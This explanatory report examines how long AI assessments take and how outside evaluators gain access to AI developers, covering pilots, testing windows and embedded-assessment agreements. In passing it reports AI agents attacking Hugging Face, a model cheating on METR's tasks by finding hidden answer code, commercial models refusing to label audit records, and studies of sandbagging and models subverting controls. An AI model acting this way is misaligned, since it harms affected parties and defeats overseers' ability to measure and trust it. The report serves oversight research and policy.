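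For now, AI mainly lets skilled assessors cover more, and they need time to check its work, as the errors in the OpenAI investigation showed. They also need a model that will do the task. Hall and Thompson tried to include Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 in their experiment, but both models refused to label the records. Rewording the instructions might have solved this. Still, an assessor who uses a commercial model depends on its developer, which may be the company under assessment.

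## How long does a real assessment take, compared with the estimates?

Published figures for how long an AI assessment takes range from 15 minutes to at least two years. Much of the difference comes from the work included. The shortest figures are for one person filling in a form about a familiar system, while the longest are for outsiders who have to obtain data, test the system and wait while people learn to use it.

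### What fits into 15 to 30 minutes

The FAIRER-Aware AI safety checklist, published by FAIRER Data, is an online form that gives an AI application a safety score and suggests ways to raise it. FAIRER Data says the 17 questions take 15 to 30 minutes, or about one to two minutes each.

The intended users include developers, data stewards, policy advisers, scientists and end-users, so someone who trained a model and someone who only reads its output may complete the same form. Most answers are boxes to tick. One question about transparency has 11, including whether the biases in the data are known and whether the algorithms are verifiable. A developer could answer from memory in a minute, but an end-user would probably have to guess. An empty box could mean "no" or "I don't know".

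The estimate also leaves out work the user may have done beforehand. The form has spaces for the scores from a separate algorithmic impact assessment and a reproducibility checklist, and for the laws and guidance the user has read. Reading the EU AI Act alone would take far more than half an hour. FAIRER Data recommends the form for a first screening. Half an hour is reasonable for that, but much too short for an outsider to find out whether the answers are true.

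### Days or weeks for an Australian form

From September to November 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tested a draft impact assessment with 21 volunteer government agencies. Staff assessed their own agencies' AI projects. The first three of the form's 11 sections cover the project's purpose, expected benefits and main risks, according to the agency's *Findings and recommendations*. If every risk is low, a senior official can approve the project at that point. Otherwise, staff complete the other eight sections, which include a legal review.

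The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* records that participants reported 43 assessments and returned 23 surveys. In 20 of the surveys, participants said the form had taken five working days or less to complete, and in four of those, less than a day.

These answers do not show how long a full assessment takes. At least 22 of the 43 assessments stopped after the third section because the risks were low. Another 14 went further, but none was finished during the pilot. Only 13 of the surveys were about the short version, so at least seven of those that reported five days or less must have been about unfinished assessments.

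The survey's wording caused another problem. A single question in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B* covers the estimated time for both the form and the whole process, in hours, days or weeks. About half the respondents did not clearly state the total. Five put it at 11 to 20 days, and three said the process was still going on. Even a clear answer of "five days" could mean one person working all week or six people spending an hour each.

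The slowest case took more than 20 working days and involved the software supplier and more than 20 officials, including specialists in privacy, law, fraud and cybersecurity. This was unusual, but 11 of the 23 surveys reported that at least five people were involved.

Legal review was a major cause of delay. Government lawyers usually needed at least several weeks to give advice, and some agencies would have had to pay for outside advice. The lawyers also wanted to know exactly which aspects of a project they were supposed to approve. Staff also had trouble rating the risk that would remain after planned safeguards, because they had to judge both the danger and how well the safeguards would work. In half the surveys, the official responsible for approval had asked for more information.

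The Digital Transformation Agency also underestimated how long its pilot would take. It extended the pilot from two months to three, which was still too short for the harder cases. The pilot was voluntary, so urgent work often came first. A compulsory assessment might have moved faster, but the lawyers would still have needed several weeks.

### Four courts that had already done much of the work

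The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice tested a 29-question form in 2024. Staff in Spain and Estonia assessed systems that transcribe speech, staff in France assessed a tool that disguises people's identities in published judgments, and staff in Italy assessed a system that assigns criminal cases. Quiniou (2025) writes in *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* that the staff, whom the commission supported at several meetings, had no difficulty using the form. The report does not give the time they took or describe any delays, though it mentions a request to clarify two questions and complaints that others did not suit low-risk systems.

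The trial is more useful for showing why insiders can answer quickly. Participants had already audited their systems, in varying depth. In Italy, the court's own team and outside parties had looked for bias in the data and the model. The French team had found that its tool disguised foreign place names less reliably than French ones, and had corrected the problem. For these teams, filling in the form partly meant writing down what they already knew.

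Quiniou wants to reword several questions, including whether anyone can audit the source code and whether a trade secret might prevent it. The French developers could answer immediately, but an outsider might have to request the code and wait for the supplier's lawyers to reply. All four systems were also fairly low-risk, so the trial provides little evidence of the effort needed to assess software that predicts the outcome of a case or helps a judge decide one.

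### Two years for medical AI

NHS England has published lessons from independent evaluations of 13 medical AI products, such as tools that help doctors read mammograms and lung scans. Of the three programmes, this is the closest to third-party assessment, because universities and other outside organisations carried out the evaluations. They examined eight aspects of each product, including its safety, accuracy and cost, and how well it fitted into the hospitals that used it. NHS England advises allowing at least two years to evaluate a product at several sites.

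The evaluators had two months to refine the scope of their work and another two to write a detailed plan. After that, many still needed research approval and contracts with hospitals. They also had to record how each hospital worked before the AI arrived, then give staff time to get used to it. Each of these two steps took several months, as did the planning. For a stroke tool in a project covering 34 sites, the evaluators set aside six months just to study existing practice.

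Disputes over data caused several delays. Evaluators, suppliers and hospitals disagreed about whether suppliers could pass on data or evaluators had to get it from the hospitals, and about who should anonymise it. Some teams believed they were doing a routine check of a service, which does not require research approval, but hospitals and the managers of national datasets refused to release data until they saw proof of approval. Some hospitals also required evaluators to sign the same data-sharing agreement again every year.

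Hospitals sometimes changed their minds about taking part, or used the AI less than expected. One team planned to compare four hospitals that had a tool for analysing chest images with four that did not. It had recruited only two hospitals to use the tool when it learned that their clinicians were not relying on the results to treat patients. The team switched to comparing the AI's output with past clinical decisions, and planned to survey 60 clinicians about how they would use the tool. These changes let the study continue, but clinicians' predictions of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than observations of it.

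The extra time could be worthwhile. Some evaluators got different accuracy results from the supplier's and found ways to improve the algorithms. In the stroke project, interviews with clinicians helped the team separate the effect of the AI from the benefit of letting doctors view scans remotely.

The two-year figure is still partly a forecast. When Unity Insights reviewed the programme for NHS England in early 2023, only four of the 13 evaluations had even interim results. Unity Insights was also an evaluator of two of the products, so it knew the work well but had some interest in recommending generous timetables. Much of the two years is spent waiting. A hospital checking a product's security and accuracy before buying it would not need to wait for effects on patients, though it might face the same disputes about data.

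### A budget for one assessment

No published study appears to have timed outsiders using an assessment tool and compared their times with the tool's estimate. Tokas and colleagues came close in their Norwegian study of ALTAI, where they completed a standard form as outsiders, but they did not report their hours. For now, anyone planning an assessment has to estimate the total by adding up the time for each part.

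The Carnegie Mellon pilots give a measure of interview time, which is one part of an assessment. Kim and colleagues conducted 11 interviews about two systems, each lasting one to two hours, or 11 to 22 hours in total. Two researchers attended most of the interviews. If two had attended all of them, the assessors would have spent a combined 22 to 44 hours interviewing.

An assessment of the housing tool alone could easily need 11 interviews: the seven people the researchers met, plus a senior caseworker, an adviser from a housing charity and two applicants. The budget below is for a team of two. The length of the interviews comes from the study, and the other figures are assumptions.

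| Work | Person-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Holding 11 interviews | 22–44 | One to two hours each, with both assessors present |
| Preparing for interviews and writing them up | 22–44 | Assumed: two to four hours per interview |
| Requesting, reading and checking records | 20–60 | Assumed |
| Testing the tool | 40–120 | Assumed |
| Agreeing on standards, scoring separately and resolving differences | 12–30 | Assumed |
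| Writing the report and correcting errors | 24–50 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **140–348** | |

At 40 hours a week, this is roughly two to four and a half weeks of full-time work for both people. The interviews take up about an eighth to a sixth of the total, so a client who budgets only for them will run out of money early.

The estimate for testing is the least certain. The assumed range is not excessive, since the team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiment spent up to 160 person-hours on the first stage alone. If the supplier refuses to provide records, the assessors will spend less time reading but will need to do more testing, and some questions will remain unanswered.

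The budget also excludes the agency's own time. Interviewees would spend another 11 to 22 hours in interviews, and someone would have to find the files. The budget doesn't include waiting either, and a month of work could take half a year if the agency's lawyers and the supplier's lawyers each need several weeks to agree on access. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment, ideally after every stage of development, although later rounds should be quicker because the assessors will know the system.

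### Why estimates run short

A short estimate usually assumes the person filling in the form already knows the answers. The FAIRER-Aware checklist has a box for whether people can override the system's significant decisions. The housing tool's developer knows there is an override button and can tick the box in seconds. An outsider could spend a morning confirming that caseworkers have permission to use the button, asking whether they ever do, and looking for examples in the log. They might find that using it requires a manager's approval, which nobody has ever requested.

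Estimates also tend to count only one respondent's time. Suppose four people each spend 30 minutes on a form and then meet for an hour to discuss where their answers differ. That takes six person-hours, 12 times the half-hour estimate, and doesn't include checking any documents. A calibration round like the one the Norwegian analysts held would add more time.

A tool's author cannot easily predict how long it will take to get access, since that depends on the supplier, the lawyers and the contract. But an estimate that leaves out this time, or the time needed to follow up surprises, is misleading for an outsider. The assessors who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents planned to stay two days but stayed six, because the evidence raised questions that nobody had foreseen.

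Averages can also be misleading if most completed cases are easy. The Australian figures mainly reflect low-risk projects, many at an early stage. A department that used them to plan the assessment of a benefits system would probably allow a week for work that could take months.

Having very little information can make an assessment faster. The students who assessed the impact of an imaginary chatbot from a one-paragraph description finished in an 80-minute class because they had no test reports to read and nobody to interview. A quick assessment may mean that the system is simple, that the assessor knows it well, or that there was little to examine.

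### Days allowed for testing new models

Assessors of the most advanced models often have a fixed period before release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a suitable period for most evaluation methods and serious risks. That time is meant to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing problems with them, running them and analysing the results. The right period depends on the risk and on how new the method is.

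Developers have often allowed much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside assessors had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects similar figures from developers' and assessors' reports up to April 2026.

| Model | Release | Outside assessor | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
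| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI, the US government's testing centre | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

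Every period listed for 2026 is less than a third of the 20 business days in the Code. Of the recent models, GPT-5 came closest to that length. METR received access four weeks before the model's release, and the evaluation took three weeks.

The list is incomplete, since many developers do not publish the length of outside tests. miclchen also compiled it with an AI model's help and only spot-checked the entries. The list is good evidence that short periods are common, but it is too limited to establish the typical period or whether periods are getting shorter. A short period also does not necessarily mean that a developer has broken the Code. GPT-4.5 came out before the Code existed, and developers that have signed it do not need outside assessors if a new model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

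Sometimes an assessor gets no time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Days are also a crude measure of effort. Ten people working for three days put in 30 person-days, more than one person working for the Code's full 20. Charnock and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the number of assessors stays the same, so that more time always means more expert hours. In practice, team sizes vary a lot. Microsoft, for example, had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, though, as miclchen points out, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent third party. A large team can run many existing tests at once, but it may still have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next.

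A deadline does not fully explain the short testing periods. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) announced the release on 23 April. OpenAI needed some of the two weeks between testing and release to study the findings and make changes, but it might have been able to give SecureBio a few more days, or time to test the changes.

### What assessors drop when time is short

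Assessors with three weeks or less mostly reuse what they have. Charnock and colleagues write that in this time assessors can run public benchmarks, try basic prompts and look for obvious weaknesses. Assessors usually don't have time to invent tests, adapt old ones to the new model, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat runs that failed.

These omissions tend to make a model look less capable than it is. If a model fails a task that involves writing and running code, it may lack the ability, or the test software may have crashed. An assessor with another week could fix the software and try again, but one who has run out of time might record a failure, which readers could mistake for evidence of safety.

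An assessor with too little time can decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, for a release on 5 February. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This was probably more useful to readers than a clean result from tests that Apollo considered inadequate.

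Assessors can also easily miss out on a final check of the safeguards, because it can only happen after the developer has finished changing them. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5 and that outside testers it had brought in had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration. Assessors need time with the version that customers will use, so extra days at the start of an assessment would not solve this.

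More time would not resolve every inconclusive result. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by finding hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it left those attempts out, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate.

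METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Running the same tasks for another month would probably have produced more cheating. METR would have needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and writing those takes time before an assessment begins. Without them, it relied partly on OpenAI's own scores and long-term trends to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Assessors who have only a week with each model need to spend the months between releases preparing.

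### When half an hour is enough

Short tools are valuable because nobody can spend a month investigating every AI system. Suppose an agency uses 40 systems. Fully assessing them all would take 5,600 hours, at the budget's lower figure of 140 hours each. If the agency first spends eight hours screening each system and finds that 30 are clearly low-risk, it will need 320 hours for screening and 1,400 to assess the other ten, or 1,720 in total. The eight hours and the number of low-risk systems are assumptions, but screening would still save time if it took somewhat longer and found somewhat fewer low-risk systems.

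The Australian form works this way. Staff who completed only the early sections generally found the process straightforward, and nearly two-thirds of respondents across all the surveys said the form had helped identify risks that existing procedures would have missed. Participants in the Carnegie Mellon study also suggested focusing on high-risk uses to make full assessments feasible.

Screening fails when someone rates a dangerous system as low-risk. Participants in the Australian pilot reported only two high-risk projects out of 43. Agencies may have been cautious about what they built, but the Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges that some staff may have missed risks because they knew too little about AI. It plans to add more objective criteria and to have staff rate each risk before taking safeguards into account. This should help, because an official who overestimates a safeguard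 could otherwise exempt a risky system from the assessment that would have tested it.

The best screening questions are about facts that an insider can state quickly and an outsider can easily check, such as whether the system influences decisions about housing or medical care, how many people it affects, and whether they can appeal. Whether the system is fair or secure is a poor screening question because answering it properly requires the full assessment. The agency should also commission full assessments of a few randomly chosen systems from the low-risk group. If any of them is dangerous, the agency should screen the rest of the group again.

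## Why would a developer grant access, and who controls what is published?

An agency can decide which of its systems need a full assessment, but it usually cannot order the companies that built them to give assessors access. Developers grant access when they expect to benefit, when a customer insists, or when a law requires it. A company that grants access voluntarily can also set conditions on what the assessor publishes.

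### What a developer gains and what it risks

The most obvious benefit to the developer is credibility. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company uses outside assessors because they help confirm its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all the evidence behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The company would rather show that evidence to outsiders and have them publish their conclusions.

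A developer may grant access because the trust it earns can be worth a lot of money. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the pressure on Anthropic to reassure investors about safety before a share sale expected to value it at more than $2 trillion. A small supplier has a similar motive if a housing agency prefers tools that outsiders have assessed.

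A developer may also learn about a fault before it causes harm. The first on-site assessments found weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed. But a confidential assessment would provide the same benefit, so this is a reason to give an assessor access but not necessarily to let them publish.

The developer has to weigh these benefits against staff time, possible leaks and legal liability. If an assessor reports that a housing tool ranks disabled applicants too low, for example, the developer can no longer say that it did not know. An applicant's lawyer could use the report against the developer if it fails to fix the fault. Some companies may therefore prefer not to have their systems assessed.

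The supplier also pays for much of the assessment, while other people get much of the benefit. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last could lose a home, and the supplier might lose nothing. Even a well-run supplier will therefore probably want less scrutiny than applicants would, which is the main economic argument for legal duties.

In theory, buyers could solve part of this problem by treating a refusal as a warning. Suppliers with good systems would volunteer, which would make those that refused look worse and give more of them a reason to agree. This works only if buyers can tell a serious assessment from a superficial one, because otherwise most suppliers will choose whichever is quicker.

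### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers that have signed it to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose the most serious risks. It makes exceptions for models similarly safe to one already assessed and for developers that searched early for a qualified evaluator but could not find one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. A developer could argue that ordinary queries are enough for a particular test, while the assessor might want access to the model's internals.

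Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The rules do not give a university team or a non-profit the right to demand access on its own initiative.

In July 2026, Illinois made annual audits compulsory for major AI developers. The audits check developers against their own promises, which gives a company some influence over how hard its audit will be. A company that promises to "monitor internal agents" might pass by monitoring only some of them, while a promise to monitor 99% of their activity is much easier to fail. Such an audit can establish whether a company did what it said, but readers still have to judge whether that was enough.

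New York City's law on hiring software shows how a duty to commission audits can work in practice. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

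If a tool selects 30% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum, so an employer with a poor result can comply by posting it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rule. A law that makes the company decide whether it needs an audit should at least require it to publish that decision and the reasons.

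### The pledges of September 2026

Outside assessors still get most of their access to the leading AI companies by invitation. Those invitations became much broader after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside assessors inside the leading companies, and IT之家 reports that his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access".

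Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker commitment than Altman's, because a company could honour it by giving an assessor a few weeks with selected data, which is much less access than employees normally have. Much of the later argument about OpenAI is over which of the two promises to judge it by.

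Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might "not amount to much", because the assessors might lack access or resources, or the company might ignore their findings when making important decisions. Apollo proposed building each assessment around specific safety claims that the assessor would try to verify or disprove. Readers could then recognise a narrow assessment more easily, because they would see which claims the assessor had been unable to test.

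### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, describes the publication terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of its models' architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it does not reveal the information itself. Anthropic also encourages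 its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

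A reader of this report can learn what METR concluded and roughly how much of the support is hidden, but cannot check the reasoning. That is a serious limitation here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is so.

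The redaction terms METR describes also appear broader than those Anthropic had announced. METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post, while Anthropic's announcement referred to narrow, preset categories. The terms may differ because the assessment had its own agreement. Assessors could avoid this confusion by publishing the exact redaction clause with each report.

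Even so, these terms gave METR more freedom than it had in June, when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noted then that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. A company with a right of approval can hold up an entire report, and readers may never learn that it existed. If the assessor can disclose that a report was redacted, readers at least know that something is missing. Even with redactions, the report on Anthropic led to concern about how close companies are to automating AI research, and to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

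### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI agreed a separate task with each. The table compares two of these agreements with the one between METR and Anthropic.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Staff or length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
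| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developer's controls, and whether the company would notice | Six people for four months | Redactions of confidential information; a special rule for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks | Redactions of non-public information; no results about models used only inside the company |

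METR's new work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have agreed in outline to a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in examining models' internals, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it plans to publish some.

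Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is particularly important because it would have prevented Transluce from publishing results about the unreleased prototype that led the Hugging Face attack. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. That is useful if the committee acts on those concerns, but the public would not be able to tell what the committee had read.

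When Transluce announced the pilot, which is due to start in early December, it said its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

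### Publishing what employees say

Apollo has agreed to an unusual rule that it may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records or if OpenAI confirmed it, but not on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that the company had refused an attestation and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

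Part of this rule is defensible, because an assessor should try to confirm a serious statement before publishing it. But the rule also lets the company under assessment decide whether the public hears statements that no record can confirm, such as an engineer's account of pressure from a manager.

Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but is not on an approved list. An engineer worried about a project might well keep quiet if the company will learn about the conversation. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

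Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None would have access to the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Slack messages could also show what employees thought at the time, before they had a reason to prepare an answer for an assessor.

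### Have the companies kept their promises?

Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors and voluntarily starting valuable work, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, which he finds plausible. The company did not mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that it may be retreating from it.

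OpenAI's defence is partly that the work is new. It told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for judging its safety claims. This is a reasonable way to run a first pilot, since a narrow assessment with good data can be more useful than a month of unstructured time in an office. But Altman had promised something else, and OpenAI could have said plainly that what he promised would take longer.

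By early December, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about whether even the narrower terms were being met. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen also objected to Apollo speaking publicly while talks continued.

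This disagreement was possible because OpenAI's announcement promised "selected" models, training checkpoints and "relevant" data for the first stage without saying who would make the selection or decide what was relevant. Apollo had agreed to assess four broad claims, including that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. Data from one part of one model's training could help assess a claim about training, but it is very weak evidence of how other models behave when employees use them. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could not settle most of the claims, however skilled its team. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo that Faisal quotes.

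Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It accepted them anyway, probably because limited access seemed better than none and might lead to more. It also secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, the public might have learned about the narrower scope only from a final report, or not at all.

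Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to what the companies promised in September, since METR's access resembles that of an internal team and staff can speak to METR more freely. IT之家, however, describes concerns that assessors invited by a company face conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do, and calls for stronger government regulation. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that assessors need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

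### Payment and other threats to independence

METR is not charging Anthropic for its work, and Transluce is not charging OpenAI. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. This removes the most familiar conflict of interest, in which an auditor goes easy on a client to keep getting paid.

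An assessor that charges no fee still needs an invitation. If it publishes a damaging report, it might not be invited back, which would do serious harm to an organisation whose reputation depends on inside access. Someone also has to fund the free work, and few charities could pay for annual assessments of every housing tool. Fees are probably unavoidable for ordinary systems. The agency could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing and paying the assessor itself, or by fixing the whole fee in advance so that it does not depend on the result.

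Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve on site, where METR's team works in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's computers and tools. At OpenAI, Transluce will use computing power that the company pays for, and OpenAI must approve each member of the team, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use them to exclude someone known for asking awkward questions. The company should have to give a reason for each refusal, and the assessor should publish the number of refusals.

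Goodfire's position is the least clear. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, helping a developer debug its training is different from judging the result, and Goodfire would be a poor choice to audit a training run it had helped fix.

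Personal ties are common in a small field. Miles Brundage, who heads the audit standards organisation AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such experience helps an assessor know where to look. The tie becomes a problem when the assessor holds shares in the developer, hopes to return there or has to judge a former colleague's work. OpenAI's protocols for its new programme cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

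Transluce will document the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' access, resources and freedom. Transluce has some of the freedom the standard covers. It can use some of its own tools and tests and has editorial control, but OpenAI decides on additional access and can ask for redactions. Readers can use the standard to see where an assessor lacked freedom, even when the assessor did good work.

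An assessor may also need to keep the test questions secret from the developer. MINT Research describes privately run tests designed for this. Staff at Google DeepMind write that, in one arrangement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This helps the assessor keep control of the test, but the assessor may still have little control over which model the company supplies.

### Legal protection for assessors

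An embedded assessor signs a confidentiality agreement and could face a lawsuit for publishing material the company had redacted. Before the work starts, the contract therefore has to include the right to describe a redaction or report a refusal, as well as a route for urgent findings. Transluce's agreement sends disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee. None of these is a public authority, so an assessor who thought people were in immediate danger would need to know whether the contract allowed them to contact the government.

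People who test a product without an invitation may break its terms of use by trying to make it produce harmful output, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. Even a small chance of a lawsuit may deter a university researcher with no legal budget.

Developers that sign the EU Code promise not to take legal action against independent evaluators over their tests or published findings. The promise holds only if the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's policy on disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The delay gives the developer time to fix a fault before attackers learn about it. This protection applies only to general-purpose models with the most serious potential risks, so it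 would not cover someone who tests the housing company's own ranking model.

The housing agency could write similar protection into its purchase contract. Software licences sometimes forbid customers from publishing test results, so the contract should allow the agency's assessor to test the tool and publish findings after a fixed period for repairs. It should also bar the supplier from suing over good-faith work.

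### Audit cards

Readers need to know the conditions of an assessment to decide how much weight to give it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a short standard summary to accompany each report. It covers who the assessor is, what they assessed, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the results. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important details such as conflicts of interest or the level of access to the model.

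An audit card for the housing tool might record that the agency paid a two-person team for three weeks of work. The team tested the version in use on 1 December with 5,000 invented applications and interviewed 11 people. It read the supplier's fairness report but not the individual results, which the supplier refused to provide. The supplier saw a draft, asked for two redactions and got one. A buyer would learn much more from these details, which would fit on half a page, than from the words "independently audited".

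In its published advice, OpenAI asks evaluators who test safeguards to report the configuration they tested, how they tried to get past the safeguards, the software they used to run the model and how much effort they were allowed. These details matter because a weak attempt can make a system look safe. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, whose measured performance on cybersecurity tasks changed materially with the choice of software. An audit card would include this information, along with who did the test, who paid for it and what the developer removed.

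A simpler alternative is to give the whole assessment a single grade. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. A single level is easier to put in a contract or a law, but the audit card is harder to misread, because two assessments at the same level could still differ in the respect a buyer cares about.

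### Do companies act on the findings?

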